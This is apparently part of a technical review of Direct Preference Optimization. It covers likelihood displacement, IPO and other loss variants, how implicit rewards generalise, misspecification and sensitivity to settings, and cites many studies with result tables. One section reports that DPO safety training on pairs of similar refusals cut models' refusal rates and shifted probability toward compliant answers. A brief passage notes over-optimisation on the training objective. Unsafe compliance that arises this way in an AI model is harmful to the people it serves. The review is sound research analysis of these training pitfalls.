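| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

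The fall from 0.99 to 0.03 is harmless because the probability went to the same word with different capitals or a space in front. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the answers that become more likely are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse. Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can be catastrophic because it can make "Yes" much more likely.

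A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model places words on a line from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +2. A word's score is its position times a number $h$ that the model computes from the prompt, and a softmax turns scores into probabilities. If $h$ starts at 0, each word has a probability of one third. To favour "No" over "Never", training must increase $h$, because "No" is closer to agreement. When $h$ reaches 1, the model correctly ranks "No" above "Never", but the probability of "No" has fallen to 5% and that of "Never" to 2%, while the probability of the opposite answer, "Yes", has risen to 94%.

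Real models represent words with long vectors, but the same geometry applies. In the analysis by Razin and colleagues, a word's likelihood increases most when its vector points in the direction from the rejected word to the preferred one. If the two words are similar, subtracting one vector from the other cancels their shared meaning, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred answer.

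For longer answers, they derived a score called centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). A hidden embedding is the vector that a model computes from the text so far before it predicts the next token. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of these vectors over the tokens of the preferred and rejected answers:

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the condition for the preferred answer to become less likely, but uses hidden embeddings instead of full gradients. To test it, the researchers scored and ranked pairs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 judged the answers. They then trained models separately on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. For every model, the higher a group's score, the more the preferred answers' probability fell, without exception. In the lowest-scoring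 groups, the preferred answers became more likely.

A simpler measure, the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, did not predict displacement, so similar wording is a poor guide on its own. Another, which compared only the last hidden embeddings, did not predict it either. Length also matters, because a longer rejected answer adds more terms to $H_l$, and in the high-scoring pairs the rejected answer was often longer than the preferred one.

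Public datasets contain many pairs from which a model can learn little about which answer is correct. In one UltraFeedback pair quoted in *DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), the preferred answer is "Dan, the protagonist, got a coke out of the cooler" and the rejected one is "Dan got coke out of the cooler", which states the same fact. In another pair, both answers are "Female". That pair is useless but cannot cause displacement, because identical answers have identical gradients, which cancel.

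### When displacement does harm

The clearest example of DPO doing damage in a realistic setting comes from safety training. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests, had each model write two answers to every request, and used DPO on these pairs to train it to prefer refusals. On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on the test requests fell by similar amounts.

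Both answers were refusals in over 70% of the preference pairs. DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal over the other, and some of the probability that refusals lost went to answers that complied with the request. The models had written these answers themselves, so training on a model's own answers does not prevent DPO from making preferred answers less likely when the two answers in a pair are too similar.

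Filtering the pairs avoided the problem. When the researchers trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores, DPO made refusals more common. Results were similar when they kept up to 15%, but beyond that, refusals became less common than before training. Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the decline but raised the refusal rate less than filtering did.

Filtering discards most of the data, though *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) suggests that similar pairs may still hold useful information, even if a margin-based loss uses it poorly. For factual questions, the small difference between two answers can be what the model should learn, as with the one digit that separates "The treaty dates from 1648" from "The treaty dates from 1658". In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, pairs of correct and incorrect answers from the same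 model also gave the strongest factual results, so developers who filtered out all similar pairs might lose their best training examples.

Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often harmless there. A fact may have many acceptable wordings, and a model that switches between them still answers correctly. Displacement is riskier when the nearest alternative is a different name or date.

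### Where does the probability go?

Displacement also occurs on pairs that were not used in training. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback and measured the probabilities of answers to held-out questions from the same dataset. On average, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely after DPO. The preferred answers had a perplexity of 19.0, or a typical token probability of about 5%. With their modified loss, the perplexity was 4.5 and the typical token probability about 22%. The held-out questions are in-domain, so the result does not show what happens on other question sets.

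In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights on 1% of UltraFeedback for 100 passes and tracked the combined probability of the two answers in each preference pair. Under DPO, this combined probability fell steadily, so the probability of other answers must have risen. The researchers call these other answers "out-of-distribution", meaning absent from the preference pairs. They are still answers to the training questions, so a rise in their probability is different from a decline in performance on out-of-domain questions.

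The three-answer example exaggerates how much of the probability the rated answers hold. A real question has a vast number of possible answers, and any long answer has a tiny probability from the start. If the average log-probability per token is −0.92, a 200-token answer has a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁰. Nearly all the probability is always on unrated answers, so what matters is which of them gain probability. Cho and colleagues suggest that answers similar to the training pair probably lose probability too, but the combined probability of two specific answers cannot confirm this.

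*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that one training step on a single pair made both the preferred answer and a paraphrase of it more likely. The paper calls this semantic spillover. The same process could cause displacement, because making a rejected answer less likely would also make a similar preferred answer less likely.

Displacement may also take time to appear. In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on four prompts with ten possible responses. The probability of the preferred responses first rose, then fell as that of the rejected ones approached zero, and responses outside the pairs became more likely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which the preferred answer's probability rises slowly before falling.

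Yan and colleagues explain the later stage by comparing how sensitive the loss is to each answer's probability:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} / \partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)} = -\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}$$

In outcome A, the preferred answer is ten times as likely as the rejected one, so a small change in the rejected answer's probability affects the loss ten times as much as an equal change in the preferred answer's. Training increasingly suppresses rejected answers and does little to improve preferred ones. On-policy rejected answers start with a higher probability and take longer to reach this stage, which may be one reason on-policy data works better.

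This explanation is limited because the imbalance disappears if one compares equal changes in log-probability, and Yan and colleagues themselves found that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale. Their small network also trained for 500 passes over the data, and the Qwen model in *Rethinking DPO* trained for 100, whereas developers usually run DPO for one to three. Both experiments show what the loss can eventually do, but ordinary training may stop well before then.

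### Near-certain labels and IPO

The way people label preferences is another reason DPO keeps pushing rejected answers down. In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed that DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of a preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another. Log-odds grow without limit as $p$ approaches 1. Raising $p$ from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4.

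If judges always prefer one answer to another, the Bradley-Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward between them. The optimal policy then gives the rejected answer a probability of zero whatever the value of β, so the penalty β is meant to control, for moving away from the reference model, has no effect on that pair.

Real preferences are rarely so certain, but datasets can make them look that way. Suppose 80% of people would prefer the first answer. With β at 0.1, the ideal gap between the log-ratios is ln 4 / 0.1, or about 14. If the dataset has only one judgement of the pair, it records a preference of 100%, and the ideal gap becomes infinite. Azar and colleagues suggest that two-stage training may suffer less from this because a separate reward model usually doesn't fit such extreme preferences exactly, which limits how far the language model moves.

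Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the probability itself, which cannot exceed 1. The loss for each pair becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(\log \rho_\theta(x,y_w) - \log \rho_\theta(x,y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

IPO gives the margin a finite target. With β at 0.1, the target is 5, and the loss rises again if the margin exceeds it. This removes the incentive to push the rejected answer's probability towards zero, but the loss still depends only on the margin, so both answers can become less likely as the margin approaches 5. Razin and colleagues found displacement with IPO as well as DPO.

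Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on simple problems with a few possible choices, where it avoided DPO's overfitting. Its advantage is smaller in language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO, IPO and a third method, SLiC, all over-optimised models with 1 to 6.9 billion weights, which kept improving on the training objective without improving in quality. When Yan and colleagues trained a 33-billion-weight Baichuan2 model on mathematics, it answered 37.7% of in-domain questions correctly with IPO and 37.5% with DPO. On a separate mathematics test, it scored 85.9% with IPO and 86.6% with DPO. Neither difference is large enough to favour one method.

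### Changing the loss to protect the preferred answer

Several other methods change the loss so that the preferred answer's own probability matters:

- An added SFT term, $-\alpha \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, directly rewards a higher probability for the preferred answer.
- DPO-Positive (DPOP) adds a penalty when the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.
- DPO-Shift multiplies the rejected answer's log-ratio by a number slightly below 1, so that pushing it down brings less benefit.
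- Bounded DPO (BDPO), the method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, limits the benefit of pushing the rejected answer down. It replaces that answer's current probability in the loss with a mixture, $\lambda\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$.

The table shows how the losses differ on the three-answer example, with β = 1 for the DPO-based losses and a target margin of 1 for IPO.

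| Loss | Reference | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.693 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| IPO | 1.000 | 1.697 | 1.697 |
| DPO-Shift, multiplier 0.95 | 0.693 | 0.110 | 0.103 |
| DPO with an SFT term, α = 1 | 1.609 | 1.705 | 0.318 |
| DPOP, penalty weight 5 | 0.693 | 1.435 | 0.095 |
| BDPO, λ = 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.718 | 0.262 |

Adding an SFT term to DPO, or using DPOP or BDPO instead, gives outcome A a higher loss than no training. With DPO-Shift, B's loss is only slightly lower than A's, and with IPO the two are equal. DPOP can still let the unrated answer gain probability. If the preferred answer stays at 0.40 while the rejected one falls to 0.04, the unrated answer rises to 0.56, yet the penalty is zero and the loss is again 0.095.

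An added SFT term can easily dominate training. In the combined gradient, the preferred answer's part has a weight of $\beta c + \alpha$, where $\beta c$ comes from DPO and $\alpha$ from SFT. With the common values of 0.1 for $\beta$ and 1 for $\alpha$, the DPO weight is 0.05 at the start and shrinks as the margin grows, while the SFT weight stays at 1. The model then mostly learns to copy the preferred answers. If another model wrote them, this could bring back the out-of-domain decline that SFT causes. Even with a model's own answers, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined loss transferred slightly less well than DPO alone.

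When BDPO trains on a single pair and the loss never rises, the preferred answer is guaranteed to keep at least $1-\lambda$ times its original probability. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it can lose no more than half. The guarantee does not cover real training, which uses thousands of pairs that affect one another.

Cho and colleagues compared the methods on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used different training data for each test.

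| Training | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with an SFT term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| BDPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

BDPO scored highest each time and took no longer to train. But the researchers ran each configuration only once and reported each method's best combination of learning rate and number of passes. IFEval has 541 prompts, so a score near 25% has a standard error of almost 2 points, about the size of BDPO's lead over DPO.

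DPO-Shift shows that protecting the preferred answer's probability does not guarantee better answers. The multiplier of 0.95 that greatly improved perplexity on held-out answers did not improve scores on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions whose answers a language model scores out of 10. With that multiplier, Llama scored 6.44, compared with 6.51 after ordinary DPO, and Qwen scored 6.88 with both methods. Of the 16 versions of DPO-Shift that Yang and colleagues tried, 7 beat DPO with Llama and 3 with Qwen.

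They also trained models on UltraFeedback and tested them on questions from another dataset, Capybara. They report that DPO-Shift beat DPO when the multiplier was close to 1. But the judge considered how close each response came to a reference answer as well as its general quality. That favours a method designed to keep the model close to preferred answers, so the result is weak evidence of greater accuracy.

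Researchers were still working on the problem in 2026. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for conditions under which a DPO-like loss is practical to compute and doesn't drive both answers' probabilities towards zero.

### Does displacement lower accuracy on new questions?

Experiments on displacement mostly measure the probability of specific answers to specific prompts. To show that displacement explains poor out-of-domain question answering, studies must also show that models with more displacement get more unseen questions wrong. Few studies measure both displacement and accuracy on unseen questions, and the two with the most relevant results support different conclusions.

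Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) come closest to a direct test in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, using DPO, IPO and a hinge-loss method, each with six settings. They compared the average log-probability of preferred UltraFeedback answers with F1 scores on two closed-book tests, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Models that gave the preferred answers a higher probability also scored higher on both tests. The trend was similar when GPT-4o judged the answers, so differences in wording do not fully explain it.

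We would expect this correlation if displacement damaged factual recall, but it has another possible explanation. A setting that lets the model move further from its starting point could lower the preferred answers' probability and, separately, disrupt stored facts. The comparison does not distinguish displacement from this more general drift.

Judged quality, by contrast, was highest when preferred answers had a middling probability. Shi and colleagues measured it on 433 varied prompts, using a reward model to estimate how often the trained models would beat GPT-3.5-Turbo. They suggest that some displacement helps by making answers more diverse, but too much makes them erratic. Under DPO and IPO, quality often began to decline when the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens became less evenly spread, which developers could use as a signal to stop training. The same amount of displacement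 might therefore improve a model's judged helpfulness but reduce its accuracy on factual questions.

Mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues suggest the opposite. They varied the source of the preferred and rejected answers and tested Baichuan2-13B on in-domain problems and on SuperCLUE-Math, a separate problem set. They used answers from the larger Baichuan2-33B as a substitute for on-policy data. The middle columns show how the average log-probability per token changed for the answers in the pairs.

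| Preferred / rejected answers from | Change, preferred | Change, rejected | In-domain accuracy | SuperCLUE-Math accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | – | – | 12.2% | 58.8% |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | −0.05 | −0.06 | 14.4% | 64.6% |
| Dataset / Baichuan | +0.05 | −0.31 | 9.2% | 61.8% |
| Baichuan / Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 12.8% | 57.0% |
| Dataset / Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 9.3% | 52.9% |

The only version with displacement had the highest accuracy on both tests. The version whose preferred answers gained the most likelihood had the lowest accuracy on SuperCLUE-Math, almost 6 points below the starting model. When the 33-billion-weight model was trained with dataset solutions as preferred answers and its own answers as rejected ones, the preferred answers also became much more likely, but the model's accuracy on SuperCLUE-Math fell from 84.4% to 79.0%.

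Yan and colleagues say on-policy data works well because the probability of its rejected answers falls slowly. This explanation fits the best version but not the others, since the rejected answers' probability fell most in the version with the second-highest accuracy on SuperCLUE-Math. These comparisons show that a rise in the preferred answers' probability is not a reliable sign that DPO will transfer to new questions. They cannot rule out that displacement is harmful, because the source of the answers affects what the model learns as well as how the answers' probabilities change.

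## Why does a preference learned on one kind of question not apply to another?

DPO trains a model to rank the two answers in each preference pair, but the model often ranks answers less accurately on new kinds of question. One reason is that DPO changes the probabilities of particular words, so a preference may not apply to answers that make the same point in different words. Another possible reason is that the model cannot fit all the preferences at once, so what it learns depends on which pairs of answers are in the training data. Most of this evidence is about ranking, though, and a model that ranks answers well may still be unable to write a correct one.

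### The implicit reward

The implicit reward that DPO uses in training can also score answers to new questions:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose a question never appeared in training, but training on other questions has raised the log-probability of answer A from −20 to −18 and lowered that of answer B from −15 to −16. With β at 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so A ranks above B by implicit reward, although the model is still about seven times as likely to write B. Since all implicit rewards start at zero, any such ranking of answers to a new question is a side effect of updates made for other questions.

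The alternative is an explicit reward model, the kind that developers train for reinforcement learning. It adds a linear layer to a language model:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

Here $h(x,y)$ is the hidden embedding at the end of the answer, and $u$ is a vector of trained weights. An explicit reward model can start from the same language model as DPO and learn from the same pairs with the same loss, so comparing the two shows how much the form of the reward matters.

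### Accuracy on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made this comparison with three instruction-tuned models in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They trained each model on one of three datasets: UltraFeedback; Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two chatbots' answers; and HH-RLHF (HH), where people compared an AI assistant's replies. They then measured how often each reward ranked the preferred answer first (guessing would score 50%), both on new pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets.

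| Model | Training data | Implicit, in-domain | Explicit, in-domain | Implicit, out-of-domain | Explicit, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 74.6 | 75.3 | 59.2 | 62.2 |
| Gemma-2B | HH | 70.8 | 70.8 | 59.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 81.2 | 79.1 | 64.3 | 65.3 |
| Gemma-7B | HH | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
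| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

The explicit reward was more accurate than the implicit one out-of-domain in all nine rows, although neither was consistently more accurate in-domain. The difference was largest for Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B trained on HH, where the two rewards had similar in-domain accuracy but the implicit one was 4–5 points less accurate out-of-domain.

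Most of the drop in accuracy between domains occurs with both the implicit and the explicit reward, so it is not specific to DPO. Averaged over the nine rows, accuracy fell about 13 points with the implicit reward, from 76.7% to 63.5%, and about 10 points with the explicit one, from 76.6% to 66.3%. Some of the loss common to both may come from harder test sets, or from judges who valued different things.

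The implicit reward matched or beat the explicit reward on some distribution shifts. With Gemma-2B trained on Arena, the implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. When the training data was HH, the two were equally accurate on WebGPT, a set of long answers to questions, and the implicit reward was 1.3 points more accurate on summaries. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the implicit reward trained on Arena averaged 60.1% and the explicit reward 56.3%, a gap that came mainly from reasoning questions. With the other two training sets, the explicit reward scored higher on RewardBench, by about 6 and 7 points.

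These datasets differ in both questions and answers, so Lin and colleagues also changed one at a time. In one test they changed the questions from Reddit posts to news articles, and in the other they used a different model to answer the UltraFeedback questions. The explicit reward was more accurate in both. *RMGAP* (2026) reports a larger difference among newer models. The implicit reward of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model averaged 55.4%, compared with 68–70% for two strong explicit reward models. However, the three models were trained on different data, so the form of the reward may explain only part of the difference.

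### Why particular words matter

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out how one training step changes the reward of an answer outside the training data. To simplify the mathematics, they assumed that hidden embeddings stay fixed and only the final layer learns. For an explicit reward, a step on question $x$ changes the reward of a new answer $\bar y$ to a new question $\bar x$ by

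$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_w)-h(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model ranks the training pair wrongly. The reward rises if the new answer's embedding is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's. Since answers with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, they need not share any words.

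For an implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of two embeddings by a coefficient. For token $a$ in the new answer and token $b$ in the preferred training answer, the coefficient is

$$\mathbb{1}[a=b] - p(a) - q(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. $p$ is the model's next-token distribution at $b$'s position, and $q$ is its distribution at $a$'s position. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match, but it can be negative when they differ, especially if each is likely in the other's position, as synonyms often are. Rewarding one word can therefore lower the reward of its synonym.

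Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" (probability 0.4), "certainly" (0.3), "no" (0.2) or "nope" (0.1). A small DPO step raises the final-layer score of "yes" by 0.1 and lowers that of "no" by 0.1. The log-probability of "yes" rises by about 0.08, that of "no" falls by about 0.12, and those of "certainly" and "nope" each fall by about 0.02. The model has learned to prefer "yes" to "no", but nothing about "certainly" or "nope". An explicit reward would favour "certainly" if its embedding resembled that of "yes".

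Razin and colleagues proved that, for one-token answers and fixed embeddings, the implicit reward's accuracy on answers absent from training stays at 50% no matter how long training lasts. New questions are less of a problem if the answers stay the same. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves that DPO and similar methods can rank the same two answer tokens almost perfectly on new questions from the training distribution, even when some training labels are wrong. The proof requires enough data and a clear separation between the two kinds of question.

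Full training changes the embeddings too, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction on four small models. They trained the models to prefer agreement with a statement ("In my view, the answer is yes") to disagreement ("My judgement: no"). Both types of reward ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the team reworded the answers, for example to "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit reward still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit reward ranked only about 2% correctly. Its accuracy may have fallen so far below chance because both rewordings of agreement began with "My", as did half of the rejected answers in training.

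### New wording and new subjects

In a more realistic test, the same researchers trained six models with 1 to 8 billion weights each on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They separately trained the models on 1,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | New pairs from the same dataset | 64.6 | 75.2 |
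| UltraFeedback | Those pairs, reworded or translated | 60.2 | 66.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 72.0 | 62.1 |
| Mathematics | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.2 | 97.1 |
| Mathematics | Another mathematics dataset | 51.5 | 98.8 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51.7 | 50.5 |

The second mathematics dataset gives the strongest support for the wording explanation. Both rewards were 97% accurate in-domain, but the implicit reward fell almost to chance on this dataset, which covers the same subject with solutions from a different source. The results for reworded UltraFeedback answers are less clear. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one on these answers, but its accuracy fell only 4.4 points from its in-domain level, while the explicit reward's fell 8.7. Razin and colleagues argue that even the in-domain test involves new wording, which would explain why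 the implicit reward started lower.

After UltraFeedback training, the implicit reward was almost 10 points more accurate than the explicit reward on mathematics and code. In the earlier study by Lin and colleagues, however, Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with the explicit reward and 71.7% with the implicit one. Neither type is therefore reliably better when the subject changes. The amount of training data may explain the difference, because Lin and colleagues used around 100,000 examples, compared with 2,000 in the later study. An explicit reward may need more data before it works well on new subjects.

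Razin and colleagues also found that a DPO model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. This counts against a common explanation for the implicit reward's weakness, which is that a DPO model has to learn to write good answers while an explicit reward model only has to recognise them. Their test used Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. After training on 1,000 networks, the DPO model wrote no valid routes, even for networks in its training data, but its implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward.

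A model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ even though the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta$ and $\beta$ are both 0.1, that factor is about 2.7, so a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a correct answer remains negligible.

Two other differences between explicit and implicit rewards did not explain the results. An explicit reward normally uses only the embedding of an answer's last token, while an implicit reward depends on the embedding of every token and on a reference model. In tests with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the pattern remained when the researchers based the explicit reward on the average embedding of all tokens, and when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward.

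### When the model cannot fit the preferences

*Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) traces poor results to the assumption in DPO's derivation that the model can represent any probability distribution over answers. A real model has far fewer weights than there are combinations of question and answer, so it cannot represent many sets of implicit rewards. Statisticians call an estimator misspecified when the truth lies outside the range of possibilities it can represent.

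With unlimited data, DPO selects the reachable implicit reward $r$ that minimises

$$\sum_{x,y,y'} n(x,y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y \succ y' \mid x)\,\|\,p_r(y \succ y' \mid x)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of times the data compares two answers, $p^*$ is the true probability that a judge prefers the first, and $p_r$ is the probability implied by $r$. If the model cannot fit every comparison, it fits the most frequent ones best.

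Gopalan and colleagues illustrate this with three answers and a model that has one adjustable weight. Any change to the weight that raises the score of the good answer lowers the score of the best one, and vice versa. The table shows their example with β = 1.

| Answer | True reward | Before DPO | Data mostly compares good and poor | Data mostly compares best and good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 33% | 9% | 51% |
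| Good | 2 | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Poor | 1 | 33% | 24% | 31% |
| Average reward | – | 2.00 | 1.85 | 2.20 |

When the data mostly compares the good answer with the poor one, DPO learns that comparison correctly but makes the best answer the least likely of the three. Noise in the labels is not the cause, because they follow the true preferences. The model reverses the best answer's ranking against the other two, whereas likelihood displacement can leave the ranking of two answers intact. Reinforcement learning with the correct reward would have made the best answer more likely.

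*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) concludes that DPO and two-stage training can both find the best model when nothing limits what the models can represent, but that their results can differ when the language model cannot represent the ideal policy.

The same problem could weaken transfer, because a training set may rarely include the comparisons that matter for a new kind of question. It is harder to say how large the effect is in practice. Language models have billions of weights, and the analysis assumes that a large β keeps the model close to its reference. The experiments on implicit rewards used β values of only 0.01 and 0.03.

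The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to each answer's implicit reward during training:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta_w-\delta_l\big)$$

A penalty restricts these numbers to the part of the reward that does not affect which reachable model is best. In the three-answer example, the true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The extra numbers absorb 2.5, 2.5 and 1, leaving 0.5, −0.5 and 0, which the model can represent. The model then raises the best answer's probability whichever comparison is most common. The extra numbers are tied to the training examples and are not used when the model answers questions.

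### AuxDPO on exam questions

Gopalan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options. They trained the in-domain versions on pairs of correct and incorrect answers from MMLU-Pro, and the out-of-domain versions on UltraFeedback. The table gives the percentage of the model's generated answers that were correct.

| Subject | Starting model | DPO on UltraFeedback | AuxDPO on UltraFeedback | DPO on MMLU-Pro | AuxDPO on MMLU-Pro |
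|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 25.4 | 27.1 | 39.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 |
| Biology | 55.9 | 52.4 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 86.9 |
| History | 38.1 | 32.6 | 47.4 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Law | 27.3 | 23.6 | 34.5 | 42.2 | 48.0 |
| Mathematics | 11.8 | 16.5 | 22.3 | 29.0 | 30.8 |
| Engineering | 10.2 | 17.8 | 32.2 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

DPO raised overall accuracy by 21 points with in-domain training but by less than 2 with out-of-domain training. Out-of-domain training lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.5 points in biology, economics, health, history and law, which had the highest starting accuracy of the ten subjects for which the paper gives scores. The other five improved from lower starting scores, some near the 10% expected from guessing. Training on UltraFeedback may have helped the model produce a usable answer in its weak subjects while disrupting what it could already do in its strong ones.

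AuxDPO scored 12 points higher than DPO out-of-domain and 5 points higher in-domain, and it improved on the starting model in all ten subjects. This fits the misspecification argument but does not confirm it, because IPO and DPOP, which were designed to fix other problems, also beat DPO by about 5 points out-of-domain. If the argument is right, AuxDPO should help most when few weights can change. Gopalan and colleagues report a clear advantage when they trained only the last layer or a small LoRA, but the large gains in the table come from full fine-tuning, where misspecification should be milder.

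### Ranking an answer and writing one

A model generates answers according to their probabilities, not their implicit rewards. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues therefore measured how often a model gives the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one. Most of the preference-tuned models they tested did so for less than 60% of pairs in common datasets. On one set of instructions, Zephyr-7B-DPO scored 42%, or 54% when adjusted for length, although perfect training would typically have reached 98–99%. DPO rarely corrected the ranking of pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly.

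A model may correctly rank one answer as more probable than another yet write neither, so its ranking is a poor guide to what it will write. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training but moved in opposite directions once the model was far from its reference. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) shows that a lower DPO loss does not necessarily bring a higher win rate. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) found that one variant of DPO was better at ranking in-domain pairs and another was better at writing answers.

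Poor ranking on unfamiliar data therefore does not show that a model will answer fewer unfamiliar questions correctly. Ranking matters more directly when developers use the reward to choose further training data. Lin and colleagues had Gemma-2B write eight answers to each of a new set of prompts, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and ran DPO on those pairs. After the first round of DPO, the model's win rate against GPT-4 on a test of instruction following was 10.1%. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward but only to 11.1% with the implicit one. Less accurate ranking thus led to answers that were preferred less often, though the test did not measure whether they were factually correct.

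The MMLU-Pro experiment is closer to question answering because it scored the model's generated answers. It shows that DPO on general conversations can bring little benefit on exam questions, but it did not measure how much the learned preference depended on wording. The weak transfer could come from that dependence, from misspecification, or from a lack of exam-style comparisons in UltraFeedback.

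## Why do results change with the checkpoint, the settings and the test?

The same training method and data can raise or lower a model's out-of-domain scores, depending on the settings, when training stops and how the test extracts the answers. In one DPO experiment, the difference between the best and worst settings was larger than the gain from DPO. In an SFT experiment on long worked solutions, scores on science questions fell, then rose far above their starting level. Researchers who try only one setting and test only one checkpoint can therefore mistake a poor setting or an early stop for a failure to generalise.

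### How much do DPO's settings matter?

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, ran DPO many times, changing only β and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They first fine-tuned each of five pretrained Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, on about 1.9 million examples from Dolci, an open collection of instruction data. They then ran DPO on 258,622 preference pairs from the same collection. They tested the same nine combinations of settings on every model (learning rates of 1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶ with β at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04), plus between one and nine more that suited its size.

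One of their measures was an Elo rating, the system that ranks chess players. A language model judged each trained model's answers against those of other models, and the ratings summarise the results. A difference of $d$ points implies that the higher-rated model wins a comparison with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

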